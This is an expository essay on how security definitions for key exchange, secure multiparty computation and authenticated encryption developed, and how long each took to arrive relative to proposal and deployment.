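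An artificial example illustrates Rackoff's objection to making Test the last query. Suppose we add a rule to a secure protocol that a session answers "yes" to anyone who sends it its own session key. An adversary who must stop after Test gains nothing from this rule, since it has no key to send before then. But suppose Alice uses her session key $k$ as a one-time pad to encrypt either "buy" or "sell". An eavesdropper can compute the key that would encrypt "buy" to the ciphertext, send that key to Alice's session, and learn from the answer whether the message was "buy". If the adversary may continue after Test, it can send the session the key that Test returned and win, so the revised definition correctly rejects the protocol.

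### Two extensions that nobody can rank

People usually exchange keys to encrypt and authenticate data. In 2001 Canetti and Krawczyk, in *Analysis of Key-Exchange Protocols and Their Use for Building Secure Channels*, proved that any protocol meeting their definition is sufficient for this purpose when combined with suitable encryption and message authentication. They say that the 1993 definition does not guarantee this. Their proof depends on letting the adversary continue after Test.

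They also gave the adversary a query called session-state reveal, which returns the temporary contents of an unfinished session's memory, such as the secret exponent $x$ in a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The adversary may not use it on the tested session or its partner. Each protocol's description has to define what counts as session state, so the strength of the guarantee depends partly on that description.

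Another addition was expiry, which erases a session key from a party's memory. An adversary who corrupts that party afterwards should still be unable to recognize the old key. A Diffie–Hellman exchange can have this property, called forward secrecy, if both parties erase their exponents. A protocol that sends the session key encrypted with the recipient's long-term public key cannot, because anyone who later steals the matching private key can decrypt recordings of old exchanges. Canetti and Krawczyk gave a version of their definition without expiry for such protocols, which were common in practice.

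In *Stronger Security of Authenticated Key Exchange* (2006, presented at a conference in 2007), LaMacchia, Lauter and Mityagin argued that existing definitions still left out several families of attacks. Their model, known as the extended Canetti–Krawczyk model, or eCK, lets the adversary learn either the random numbers generated in the tested session itself or the long-term key of the session's owner. The random numbers might be exposed if a device has a bad random number generator. The adversary may not learn both secrets, because it could then compute everything the owner could. The same rule applies to the partner session. If there is no partner, the adversary may not learn the peer's long-term key, since it could have used that key to impersonate the peer.

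eCK is stronger than the 2001 model in some respects and weaker in others. Canetti and Krawczyk proved the security of a Diffie–Hellman exchange in which the parties sign their messages. This protocol fails under eCK, because an adversary can ask for the exponent $x$ in the tested session and raise Bob's public message to that power to get the key. Conversely, LaMacchia and colleagues designed NAXOS, a protocol that meets the eCK definition by combining the session's random numbers with a long-term key before using them, but it can fail if the adversary may read intermediate results from a session's memory. Cas Cremers showed in *Formally and Practically Relating the CK, CK-HMQV, and eCK Security Models* (2009) that neither definition implies the other, and that each misses attacks that the other covers. Part of the mismatch comes from how the two definitions identify partners. Cremers and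 Feltz then proposed two more models in *Beyond eCK* (2012).

More recent protocols have led to further variants. TLS 1.3 produces several keys during one connection, so a leading analysis uses a model with multiple Test queries. According to Brzuska and colleagues, the analysis identifies partners by session identifiers together with "contributive" identifiers, which can link sessions before they have finished. Researchers have also analyzed the Signal messaging protocol as a multi-stage key exchange, since it keeps changing keys throughout a conversation. One of its goals is post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. Group messaging adds more choices. *SoK* (2021), a survey of group key exchange models, distinguishes them by features such as whether membership can change and whether the group gets one key or a continuous stream.

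### An accepted core without an accepted standard

Key exchange arguably has no accepted definition. Brzuska and colleagues write that, unfortunately, this widely used primitive has no standard security notion. They compare twenty models, including their own, and see no need for any one of them to be the best. Encryption also has several definitions, but a designer who achieves security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack gets the weaker guarantees automatically. A key exchange designer has to choose which leaks matter, and a protocol secure in one model may be insecure in another.

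Key exchange arguably has an accepted definition, because its models have so much in common. The adversary controls the network and many simultaneous sessions, it can obtain some secrets, and it must not be able to tell the key of a fresh session from a random one. All of this was in the 1993 paper. The later models differ mostly in which sessions count as partners and which leaks leave a session fresh. Brzuska and colleagues built a common framework in which the freshness rule can be replaced, and they write that preventing the adversary from recognizing a real key is often considered the central goal. Canetti and Krawczyk, whose model became the main rival, say they follow "this exact same approach".

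On balance, key exchange has an accepted core definition that dates from 1993, but no accepted standard. Someone who cares mainly about whether the keys are safe to use could reasonably date the definition to 2001, but the repair that addressed this left the central test unchanged. Someone who requires the definition to cover public keys could choose 1997, 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's proposal.

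If acceptance requires a single standard definition, key exchange still has none, so we know only the minimum length of its delay. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving out such cases would make the typical delay look shorter than it is.

Deployment came well before any of these definitions. Racal-Milgo's RSA device went on sale around 1980, and MIT released Kerberos to the public in 1989. The gaps, in years, are:

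| Start event | To the 1993 definition | To the 2001 definition | If there is still no accepted definition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's proposal, 1976 | 17 | 25 | at least 50 |
| Needham and Schroeder's protocols, 1978 | 15 | 23 | at least 48 |
| Racal-Milgo's device, about 1980 | about 13 | about 21 | at least about 46 |
| Public release of Kerberos, 1989 | 4 | 12 | at least 37 |

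## Secure multiparty computation, proposed before it was defined and defined before it was deployed

Companies sold key exchange for more than a decade before anyone defined it, but secure multiparty computation had the core of a definition long before anyone outside research used it on a large scale. By then, theorists had worked for nearly thirty years on the problem, in which several people compute a joint result from inputs they keep private.

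Work on secure multiparty computation began with *Mental Poker* (Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979), which took up Robert Floyd's question of whether two people who don't trust each other can play a fair game of poker over the telephone. *Poker Protocols* (Fortune and Merritt, 1985) traces the first attempt to play without cards to a skiing holiday in 1933, when Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and others tried and failed. *Mental Poker* required that every hand be equally likely, that no card be in both hands, and that neither player have any information about the other's cards.

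"Mental Poker" first proves that two players cannot deal cards fairly just by exchanging messages. Suppose Alice and Bob each get one card from a deck of three, and consider which cards Alice could be holding, given the messages they exchanged. If there is only one, Bob can work out her card. If there are three, Alice could be holding the same card as Bob. So there must be two, and by the same argument there must be two for Bob. Any two pairs from a deck of three overlap, so both players could end up with the same card.

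"Mental Poker" proves that two players cannot deal cards fairly without a trusted third party, then gives a protocol for doing so. The proof assumes that Bob has time to check every random choice Alice might have made, whereas the protocol only has to hide the cards from someone with a realistic amount of time. Requiring that the players learn "no information" about each other's hidden cards was therefore not yet a definition, because the requirement is impossible to meet if Bob has unlimited time and perhaps achievable if he does not.

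The protocol uses a form of encryption in which two players can lock a card and then remove their locks in either order. Everyone knows a prime $n$, and a player with secret key $K$ encrypts card $x$ as $x^K \bmod n$. In a toy version, $n$ is 11, the cards are 2, 3 and 4, Alice's key is 3 and Bob's is 9:

1. Alice encrypts the cards, which gives 8, 5 and 9, and sends them to Bob in random order.
2. Bob picks one for Alice, say 5, and sends it back. She decrypts it and finds that her card is 3.
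3. Bob picks another for himself, say 8. He adds his own encryption, which gives 7, and sends that to Alice.
4. Alice removes her encryption, which gives 6, and returns it.
5. Bob removes his and finds that his card is 2.

Richard Lipton soon noticed that the encryption leaks information about the cards. The keys are always odd, and raising a number to an odd power modulo $n$ preserves whether it is a square, which anyone can quickly test. In the toy deck, 2 is the only non-square, and 8 is the only non-square among the encrypted cards, so Bob can identify the 2 before he picks. In a full deck, the leak is about one bit per card. Lipton suggested using only squares as cards, but had no guarantee that nothing else would leak.

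This problem helped motivate semantic security, and in 1982 Goldwasser and Micali produced a two-player game that provably hid every bit of a card. Games for three or more players were harder because two players could pool what they knew and work out everyone else's hand. Fortune and Merritt solved this with a trusted "Card Salesman", who shuffles the deck and then takes no further part.

### The millionaires' problem

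In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Yao recognized that poker was a special case of a much more general problem. His example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. Suppose Alice has $i$ million and Bob has $j$ million, where $i$ and $j$ are between 1 and 10. Alice has a public encryption function $E$, which only she can reverse.

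1. Bob picks a large random number $x$, computes $k = E(x)$ and sends Alice $k - j + 1$.
2. Alice decrypts the ten consecutive numbers that start there. The $j$th result is $x$, but she doesn't know which one that is.
3. She reduces all ten results modulo a random prime $p$. She leaves the first $i$ alone, adds 1 to each of the rest, and sends Bob the list along with $p$.
4. Bob looks at the $j$th number. If it equals $x \bmod p$, Alice has at least as much as he does. If not, he is richer. He tells her which.

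If Alice has 5 million and Bob has 7 million, the seventh number is one too high, so Bob learns that he is richer. He learns nothing from the other nine numbers, because Alice reduced them modulo $p$ and he can't encrypt them again to see which ones she changed.

The general problem is to compute any function of several people's private inputs. Yao gave a mathematical statement of privacy for it. For two players, Alice and Bob, the statement assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that both players follow the protocol. Afterwards, every value of Bob's input that fits what Alice legitimately knows must still look equally likely to her, up to a factor of $1 + O(\varepsilon)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, this must remain true after any further feasible calculation. For example, if Alice has 5 million and learns that Bob has more, the remaining possibilities of 6, 7, 8, 9 and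 10 million should each have a probability of about one in five.

Yao treated cheating separately. No protocol can stop Alice from acting as if she had a different fortune, so Yao counted her as cheating successfully only if her behavior was inconsistent with every possible fortune and Bob failed to notice.

### General protocols before a general definition

By 1988, theorists could in principle compute any function this way. *The Round Complexity of Secure Protocols*, Rogaway's doctoral thesis (1991), reviews the main results. In 1986 Yao gave a two-player protocol that relied on factoring being hard. One player encrypts a circuit that computes the function, and the other evaluates it without learning the values inside.

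In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended this to any number of players, provided that most are honest. They started with a protocol that is secure if everyone follows the instructions, then made the players prove, in zero knowledge, that each message complied. Goldreich and colleagues call this a compiler because it mechanically translates such a protocol into one that stays secure when some players cheat.

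The following year, two groups removed the need for any unproven assumption by giving each pair of players a private channel. One group was Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, and the other was Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård. Their protocols tolerate cheating by fewer than a third of the players.

Addition is the easy part of such a protocol. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have the numbers 20, 30 and 45 and want only the total, working modulo 100. Each splits their number into three random parts, keeps one and privately gives one to each of the others. Ann might split 20 into 71, 35 and 14, which add up to 120, or 20 modulo 100. Each then adds up the three parts they hold and announces the result. If they announce 64, 37 and 94, the sum is 195, so the total is 95. Nobody has learned more about the other two numbers than the total reveals. Multiplication takes more work, but the two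 together are enough for any computation.

These papers were much vaguer about what their protocols achieved. Yao's idea was that a bad player could do no worse than choose a different input or quit early. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson wanted their protocol to mimic a game run by a trusted party, but described this only informally and tied it to protocols in which players first commit to their inputs. As a result, Rogaway writes, people had mostly offered protocols without proof that they met any rigorously specified goals.

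### Outbidding a bid you can't read

A sealed-bid auction can be private and correct and still be unfair. The obvious way to define security is to list the properties a protocol should achieve, but the list must include more than these two.

Suppose bidders encrypt their bids with plain RSA and an auctioneer opens them all at the end. With a toy key of $N = 91$ and $e = 5$, a bid of 20 becomes $20^5 \bmod 91 = 76$. A rival who sees only the 76 multiplies it by 83, the encryption of 11/10 in arithmetic modulo 91, and gets 29, the encryption of 22. The rival has outbid the first bidder by 10 percent without learning the bid. The auctioneer still picks the correct winner for the submitted bids, since 22 is higher than 20.

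Yao's two conditions don't exclude this. The rival behaves exactly like an honest bidder whose input is 22, which doesn't count as cheating, and the privacy condition applies only when everyone follows the protocol. In *Secure Computation*, Micali and Rogaway (1991) call the problem "blind input correlation" and illustrate it with an election. A group of dishonest voters might be able to vote against whichever candidate a particular honest voter chose, without learning which candidate that was.

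A third requirement, that players choose their inputs independently, would handle the auction example. But some insecure protocols meet all three requirements. Canetti gives one in a tutorial in Rajsbaum's *ACM SIGACT News Distributed Computing Column 23*. Two players want a random string. One picks a random $s$ and announces $r = f(s)$, where $f$ is a one-to-one function that is hard to reverse. There are no inputs to keep private or independent, and $r$ is perfectly random. But the first player knows $s$, which could be disastrous if another protocol later uses $r$ on the assumption that nobody does.

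### The ideal and the real

The solution was to describe what would happen if the players had someone they could all trust, instead of listing properties. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) gives the definition in a form that became standard, which compares the actual protocol with this imagined case.

In the ideal process, an adversary $S$ controls some of the players. It sees and may replace their inputs. All players then hand their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, who computes the function $f$ and privately gives each player their result. Honest players output what they receive, and $S$ may output anything.

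The real process has no trusted party. The players run the protocol $\pi$, and an adversary $A$ controls some of them. Honest players output what the protocol specifies, and $A$ may output everything it has seen.

Let $\mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,S}(k, \vec{x}, z)$ and $\mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A}(k, \vec{x}, z)$ be the combined outputs of all the players and the adversary in each process. Here $k$ is the security parameter, $\vec{x}$ is the list of inputs, and $z$ is anything the adversary already knows. The protocol is secure if for every efficient $A$ there is an efficient $S$, controlling the same players, that makes the two processes indistinguishable. That is, for every efficient distinguisher $D$, every $c > 0$, all sufficiently large $k$, and all $\vec{x}$ and $z$,

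$$\left|\Pr[D(\mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A}(k, \vec{x}, z)) = 1] - \Pr[D(\mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,S}(k, \vec{x}, z)) = 1]\right| < k^{-c}$$

So anything an attacker can do to the protocol, it could also have done to the trusted party. $S$ is a simulator, as in zero-knowledge proofs, but it has to reproduce the effect on the honest players as well as what the adversary learns. Canetti's version assumes that most players are honest. Without that assumption, the definition has to be somewhat weaker, because nobody can prevent a cheating player from stopping the computation early.

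In an example from Micali and Rogaway, Alice and Bob each have one bit and want to know whether the bits differ, with 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". In a bad protocol, Alice sends Bob her bit and Bob announces the answer, so a dishonest Bob can announce 0 every time. In the ideal process, the simulator $S$ has to choose Bob's bit without seeing Alice's. If it chooses 0 with probability $q$, the answer is 0 with probability $q$ when Alice's bit is 0 and $1 - q$ when her bit is 1. One of these probabilities is at most ½, so a distinguisher that looks at Alice's output has an advantage of at least ½ on one of the two inputs.

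The auction fails for the same reason. A bidder dealing with a trusted auctioneer has to bid without access to anyone else's bid, encrypted or not, so can't reliably bid 10 percent more. The random-string protocol fails because the distinguisher sees all the outputs together. In the real process, the adversary can output an $s$ that matches the honest player's $r$. In the ideal process, the trusted party chooses $r$, and $S$ would have to invert $f$ to find a matching $s$.

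### From 1990 to 2000

Goldwasser and Leonid Levin published one of the first general definitions in 1990. They specified the "legal" behavior that even an ideal process would have to allow, and required every attack to be equivalent to some legal behavior. They also covered cases where half or more of the players cheat.

Micali and Rogaway circulated a draft in October 1990 and a long report in August 1991. They combined privacy and correctness into a single requirement, with the same simulator establishing both. They also insisted that a secure protocol should remain secure when used as a component of a larger one. But they restricted the definition to three or more players and to functions without randomness.

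Donald Beaver, who had discussed early ideas with them, published his own definitions in 1991. Canetti credits him with making the comparison explicit by defining a protocol as secure if it is at least as secure as the ideal process. Canetti's 2000 definition follows this approach closely. It was the first definition for adversaries with limited computing power to include a proof that secure protocols can be used as components of larger ones. It also dropped a rule against resetting the adversary during a simulation, because that rule had essentially prevented protocols from using zero-knowledge proofs.

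The accepted definition is best dated to 1991, when the explicit comparison with a trusted party appeared. Canetti's changes in 2000 affected what the simulator may do but kept that comparison. There is still a reasonable case for 2000, because a definition that excludes zero-knowledge proofs is of little use for the 1987 protocol, which depends on them.

Micali and Rogaway attribute this delay to the subject itself. A definition of secure computation has to describe several interacting algorithms, some designed to sabotage the rest, whereas a definition of encryption or signatures just describes algorithms. They had expected to clarify the idea quickly, but it took them two years. The lack of a method for making definitions can't explain most of the delay, because Yao was already citing Goldwasser and Micali's work on encryption in 1982 and simulators had been available since 1985.

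### Other protocols on the same network

Canetti's result about components applies when only one of them runs at a time. On a real network, a cheating bidder might copy a hidden bid from one auction into another that is still open. Canetti (2000), in *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols*, therefore proposed a stronger definition, known as universal composability, which appeared at a conference in 2001. The distinguisher becomes an "environment" that supplies the inputs, reads the outputs and communicates with the adversary throughout the run, so it can represent anything else happening on the network. A protocol that meets this definition stays secure alongside any other protocols. Lindell, in *On the Composition of Secure Multi Party Protocols*, argues that settings like the internet require this kind of security.

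Rogaway called such frameworks probably the most important work on definitions under way in 2004, but he found the definitions long, complex and sometimes imprecise. He was also concerned that they always involved a simulator, even for goals such as key distribution, where simulation has no obvious meaning. And he questioned whether describing an ideal protocol could capture every concern, such as whether voters can prove how they voted, which would make it easier to coerce them or buy their votes. Universal composability changes the adversary's surroundings but still compares a protocol with a trusted party, so it doesn't alter the date of the accepted definition.

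### Sugar beets

The first large deployment came in January 2008, when about 1,200 Danish farmers bid for contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only sugar processor. The farmers didn't want Danisco to see their bids, which could reveal how profitable their farms were. Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system jointly computed the market price, and none of the three could read the bids on its own. The designers assumed that all three would follow the protocol, so the auction didn't need the strongest protection that the definition covers.

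The dates before 2008 are more debatable. Yao stated the general problem in 1982, but the players in *Mental Poker* already wanted to learn nothing beyond their own cards, which is the same goal for one particular task. That makes 1979 the better date for the proposal. As for the first definition, Canetti considers Yao's early papers merely intuitive, while Micali and Rogaway credit Yao with great detail. The 1982 privacy condition is narrow, but it is mathematical, so it counts. Anyone who disagrees can use 1990, which gives a gap of 11 years from proposal to first definition instead of three. The gaps, in years, are:

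| Start event | To Yao's 1982 definition | To the 1991 definition | To Canetti's 2000 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental poker, 1979 | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Yao's general problem, 1982 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Danish auction, 2008 | −26 | −17 | −8 |

Secure multiparty computation had mature definitions in 1991, but hardly anyone could use its results. Rogaway's thesis of that year describes every earlier protocol for three or more players as computationally infeasible, largely because each small step of the computation required another round of messages. Key exchange, by contrast, was widely used before its definitions were mature. How well a primitive is defined is therefore a poor guide to how much it is used, and vice versa, but the order in which definitions and use arrive determines who bears the risk. Secure computation went twelve years without an accepted definition, which put almost nobody at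 risk because almost nobody was relying on it.

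## Authenticated encryption, in use for decades before anyone defined it

Unlike secure computation, authenticated encryption was in everyday use long before it had a definition. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and they want to prevent anyone else from reading their messages, or from altering or inventing a message without the receiver noticing.

Secrecy does not guarantee authenticity. Suppose a bank encrypts an amount with a one-time secret string of random bits, flipping each bit of the amount wherever the secret has a 1. If the secret is 0110, an amount of 1, which is 0001 in binary, becomes 0111. This cipher has perfect secrecy in Shannon's sense, so an attacker who intercepts 0111 learns nothing about the amount from it. The attacker can still flip the first bit and pass on 1111. The receiver then decrypts this to 1001, which is 9.

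### A goal that nobody announced

Authenticated encryption has no famous founding paper like the one in which Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures. Engineers combined existing methods of encrypting and detecting errors. Rogaway (2002), in *Authenticated-Encryption with Associated-Data*, writes that practitioners had long dealt with a slightly extended version of the problem, which had neither a definition nor a name. The start date of authenticated encryption is therefore the hardest of the six to fix, and the best available substitute for a proposal is the earliest published design that deliberately combined encryption with an integrity check.

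One early method was to compute a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole message, and encrypt it along with the message. The receiver decrypts both and rejects the message if they don't match. Designers hoped that tampering with the ciphertext would garble the contents so that they no longer matched. According to *Does Encryption with Redundancy Provide Authenticity?* (2001), the US National Bureau of Standards proposed such a scheme, using cipher block chaining (CBC), which mixes each message block with the previous encrypted block.

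The bureau's proposal probably dates from between 1977 and 1988, because CBC became common as a way of using the 1977 Data Encryption Standard and the bureau became NIST in 1988. Rogaway's recollections are consistent with this range. He wrote in 2004 that practitioners had known the goal for decades, and in 2012 he guessed that the 2002 definition could have come ten or even twenty years earlier if theorists had studied what practitioners were already trying to do. Military systems may have combined the two goals sooner, but secret work does not count here, just as GCHQ's did not count for public-key encryption.

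The first deployment is a little easier to date. Kerberos became public in 1989 and used its own variant of CBC. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, says the Kerberos designers implicitly assumed that encryption would also provide authenticity. If an explicit check is required, the first deployment could be the next version of Kerberos, from the early 1990s. Gligor and Donescu (2000), in *Fast Encryption and Authentication*, list it among the commercial systems that encrypted a checksum with the message.

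### The privacy game and the forgery game

The usual modern definition replaces the random choices in Goldwasser and Micali's encryption with a nonce, a value that the sender never uses twice with the same key. The nonce can be a counter, which helps because programmers often fail to generate good random numbers.

An authenticated encryption scheme is a pair of deterministic algorithms. Encryption takes a key $K$, a nonce $N$ and a message $M$, and returns a ciphertext $C = E_K(N, M)$ that is $\tau$ bits longer than the message, where $\tau$ is fixed. Decryption takes $K$, $N$ and $C$, and returns either a message or the symbol $\bot$, which means "invalid". Decrypting $E_K(N, M)$ with the same $K$ and $N$ must return $M$.

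In the privacy game, the adversary chooses nonces and messages and asks for their encryptions. In game 1 it gets the real ciphertexts under a random key. In game 0 it gets random strings of the same length, written $\$(N, M)$. It may not repeat a nonce. It outputs 1 if it thinks the ciphertexts are real, and its score is

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{priv}}(A) = \Pr[A^{E_K(\cdot,\cdot)} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\$(\cdot,\cdot)} = 1]$$

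In the forgery game, the adversary always gets real ciphertexts, again without repeating a nonce in its requests. It then outputs a nonce and a ciphertext. Its score is the probability that the receiver would accept a ciphertext that the sender never produced:

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{auth}}(A) = \Pr[D_K(N, C) \neq \bot \text{ and no request } (N, M) \text{ returned } C]$$

The forged ciphertext may use an old nonce, and the adversary does not need to know what it decrypts to. A scheme is secure if every reasonable adversary has a small score in both games. The score in the forgery game can't be zero, because a random guess succeeds with probability at least $2^{-\tau}$, which is negligible when $\tau = 128$.

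The bank's cipher passes the privacy game if it uses fresh secret bits for each nonce, but it fails the forgery game. The adversary requests an encryption of 0001, flips the first bit of the result and submits it with the same nonce. Decryption never returns $\bot$, so the forgery always succeeds. The original ways of using the Data Encryption Standard also fail the forgery game, because every string of the right length decrypts to something.

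### Repeated messages, repeated tags

The obvious way to get both properties is to combine a secure cipher with a secure message authentication code, or MAC. With a MAC, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag to check it. The standard definition requires that nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for a new message. MACs are normally deterministic, so the same message always has the same tag.

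Suppose a hospital monitor reports a patient's condition every hour. It encrypts each report with a fresh nonce, computes a tag on the unencrypted report with a separate key, and sends the tag beside the ciphertext. If the report is "no change" every hour until noon, the ciphertexts all look different but the tags are identical. When the tag changes at noon, an eavesdropper knows that the patient's condition has changed.

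In the privacy game, an adversary can request encryptions of the same message under two nonces and output 1 if the tags match. The tags always match in game 1. In game 0, the last $\tau$ bits of two random strings match with probability $2^{-\tau}$, so the adversary's advantage is $1 - 2^{-\tau}$. The cipher still hides messages and the MAC still prevents forgeries, as their definitions require, but the definition of a MAC does not require a tag to keep its message secret. A tag could include the first letter of the message and still be impossible to forge.

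*Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Namprempre, 2000) analyzed this combination and two others. Computing a tag on the message and then encrypting both hides the tag but may let an attacker change the ciphertext unnoticed. For example, if the cipher adds a bit that decryption ignores, flipping that bit produces a new valid ciphertext. Encrypting first and then computing a tag on the ciphertext is secure with a suitable MAC.

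Widely used protocols adopted all three orders. In Heninger's examples, SSH, which protects remote logins, sends a tag of the plaintext beside the ciphertext, TLS 1.2 tags before encrypting, and IPsec tags after encrypting. SSH's combination is unsafe in general but can be safe in a particular design, and SSH avoids repeated tags by including a message counter in what it tags. Whether an order is secure also depends on how the parts are defined. When Rogaway started from nonce-based encryption and a stronger kind of tag, tagging either before or after encryption worked.

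### Three definitions in 2000

The first published definition of authenticated encryption appears to be in Katz and Yung's *Unforgeable Encryption and Chosen Ciphertext Secure Modes of Operation*, presented in April 2000. The paper starts with a case in which secrecy is irrelevant. Alice sends Bob the encrypted time, and Bob proves that he has the key by returning the encryption of the time plus one. Everyone knows the time, so an attacker has nothing to learn from the ciphertext, but could impersonate Bob by producing the right reply.

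Katz and Yung defined three levels of forgery, depending on whether the forger must encrypt a given random message, any message that it knows, or any message at all, even an unknown one. Preventing the easiest of these, the last, is the hardest requirement, and it became the forgery game. They also proved that it protects against adversaries who can decrypt. If no eavesdropper has an advantage above $\varepsilon_2$, and no forger succeeds with probability above $\varepsilon_1$, then an adversary who also makes $q$ decryption requests has an advantage of at most

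$$\varepsilon_2 + q\,\varepsilon_1$$

This is because the adversary can't produce new valid ciphertexts, so almost every request returns $\bot$ and gives the adversary no information. With a million requests, each with a forgery probability of $2^{-100}$, the decryption machine adds only about $2^{-80}$ to the adversary's advantage.

*Encode-then-encipher encryption*, by Bellare and Rogaway, independently gave the same definition of authenticity. They had submitted versions of the paper as early as December 1998, but the gap is measured to publication, as it was for zero-knowledge proofs. They used the definition to examine the old belief that a message with enough built-in redundancy authenticates itself. This is true if the cipher scrambles the whole message as a single unit and behaves like a random permutation in both directions. Any altered ciphertext then decrypts to a random-looking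 string, which is very unlikely to have the right redundancy. Practitioners had the right idea but lacked a precise statement of what it required from the cipher.

Bellare and Namprempre posted their paper that May and presented it in December. They distinguished forging a new ciphertext from forging a new message and worked out how security against each relates to the standard definitions of privacy.

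### Adding the header

A packet sent over the internet has a header with its destination. Routers need to read the header, so the sender can't encrypt it, but the receiver still needs to know that nobody has changed it. Cryptographers call such information associated data.

When designers combined a cipher with a separate MAC, they could include the header in the data they tagged. Then Charanjit Jutla, a cryptographer at IBM, and others devised faster schemes that encrypt and authenticate in a single process. These schemes had no efficient way to cover a header, which their designers did not notice at first. Rogaway credits Burt Kaliski with first pointing out the need to him, and says several people working on standards later did the same.

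Authenticating a header together with an encrypted message, while keeping the header readable, is harder than it looks. Encrypting the header with the message makes it unreadable to routers. Sending the header with its own tag lets an attacker attach it to a different message. Adding a second tag over everything works, but it lengthens the packet and repeats work the scheme has already done.

Rogaway's 2002 definition adds a header $H$ to the inputs of encryption, so that $C = E_K(N, H, M)$. The privacy game still protects only $M$. In the forgery game, the adversary wins with any valid combination of $N$, $H$ and $C$ that the sender did not produce, so attaching an old ciphertext to a new header counts as a forgery. An early version had been on NIST's website since November 2001.

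### Sixteen years with the tools at hand

The privacy game is a variation on Goldwasser and Micali's test for encryption, and the forgery game closely resembles the 1984 definition of signatures. The lack of a method for making definitions therefore can't explain the sixteen-year delay after 1984. Rogaway thinks the main reason is "that nobody noticed there was anything that needed to be defined". Cryptographers had one definition for privacy and another for tags, and assumed that anyone who wanted both could simply combine them. They didn't consider that the combination might fail, or that they couldn't tell whether it worked until they had defined what it was supposed to do.

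This explanation fits theorists better than practitioners, who were well aware of the goal. Gligor and Donescu call adding integrity protection to encryption with little extra computation a "long-standing goal" that most attempts had failed to reach. The explanation also fits the last few years before the definition better than the earlier ones. Goldwasser and Micali's definition had no standard adaptation to shared keys until 1997, even for privacy alone, and Rogaway attributes that delay mostly to a lack of interest.

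One cause of that lack of interest was the divide between theorists and practitioners, who went to different conferences and paid little attention to each other's work. Theorists regarded MACs as a solved problem because they could build one from any one-way function, although the result was far too slow to use. Some of Rogaway's colleagues at IBM wrote rigorous papers for conferences but relied on intuition when they designed something practical. But he and Bellare had crossed the divide by 1993, when they defined key exchange, and they still took several more years to define authenticated encryption. The divide can explain why few people were in a position to write the definition, but not why those few took so long.

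Another cause was the preference for asymptotic definitions, which describe what happens as keys grow longer. The Data Encryption Standard has a fixed key length, so "polynomial time" has no meaning for it. Rogaway and Bellare at first thought it would be impossible to prove anything about a MAC built from such a cipher. In 1994, six years before the definition appeared, they and Joe Kilian overcame this obstacle by calculating concrete probabilities. For example, if a forger has seen the tags on a billion one-kilobyte messages, the chance of a successful forgery against a standard MAC built from the modern cipher AES is at most $2^{-55}$ greater than the chance of breaking AES itself.

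The influence of public-key encryption lasted longer. In a public-key system anyone can encrypt a message, so there is no point in stopping outsiders from producing valid ciphertexts. With a shared key, stopping them is possible and useful. Katz and Yung complained in 2000 that researchers generally held shared-key encryption to the public-key standard even though people used the two very differently. The 1997 definition accordingly covered only privacy. Rogaway recalls that if someone in the mid-1990s had shown him a cipher that also guaranteed authenticity, he might have advised them not to call it encryption.

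The most likely explanation is that lack of interest and the asymptotic style caused most of the delay until the mid-1990s, and that the public-key model then led even capable and interested people to overlook the goal. Much of the evidence is Rogaway's recollection of his own field, but Katz and Yung made their complaint independently and at the time.

The header case supports the idea that experts can simply overlook a goal. The designers of the faster schemes knew the new definition and wanted to build something practical, yet they forgot that packets have headers. People working on standards told them, and a definition followed within about two years. Contact with users seems to have shortened the delay considerably.

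### Dual counter mode

In 2001, after the first fast schemes appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA) released its own design, dual counter mode, through NIST. The agency said the design had taken a year and a half of work. Rogaway wrote in 2004 that he had broken it in less than a day and privately informed NIST. Pompiliu Donescu, Virgil Gligor and David Wagner also broke it right away.

Rogaway says he is not a skilled codebreaker, and credits his success to knowing the definition. An attacker who knows the forgery game knows to look for any new ciphertext that the receiver would accept, even if it decrypts to nonsense. Rogaway first said the break took less than a day, then a couple of hours in 2012, and then minutes in *An Obsession with Definitions* (Rogaway, 2019). All three versions support his main point, but the comparison is not a clean test because Rogaway, Donescu and Gligor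 had all recently designed competing schemes, so they had practical experience of the problem as well as a definition.

### Reused nonces, replays and second keys

The definition gives no guarantee if a sender reuses a nonce, and programming errors regularly cause this. A stricter version, called misuse-resistant authenticated encryption, lets the adversary repeat nonces as long as it never repeats the same combination of nonce, header and message. A scheme that meets this definition has to read the whole message before it can output anything, which is impractical for live video, for example. If the first bit of the ciphertext did not depend on the last bit of the message, an adversary could encrypt two messages that differ only in their last bit under the same nonce and compare the first bits of the ciphertexts. These would always match in the real game but only half the time in the random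 one, giving the adversary an advantage of ½.

In 2012 Ewan Fleischmann, Christian Forler and Stefan Lucks proposed a compromise definition for schemes that encrypt a message as they read it. Cryptographers soon claimed that a dozen entries in a design competition met it. Rogaway and colleagues then argued that the definition was wrong, partly because an attacker who can choose the beginning of a message may be able to recover a secret at its end. Under their 2015 replacement, the user can divide a message into segments, and the scheme protects each in turn.

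The basic definition also allows replays, since an attacker who resends an old ciphertext has not forged anything. Preventing replays requires the receiver to remember earlier messages. Several definitions cover this, and they differ in whether messages may go missing or arrive out of order. Rogaway and Zhang (2018), in *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions*, describe the area as "in a muddy state" and propose a common framework with an adjustable rule for which reorderings to allow.

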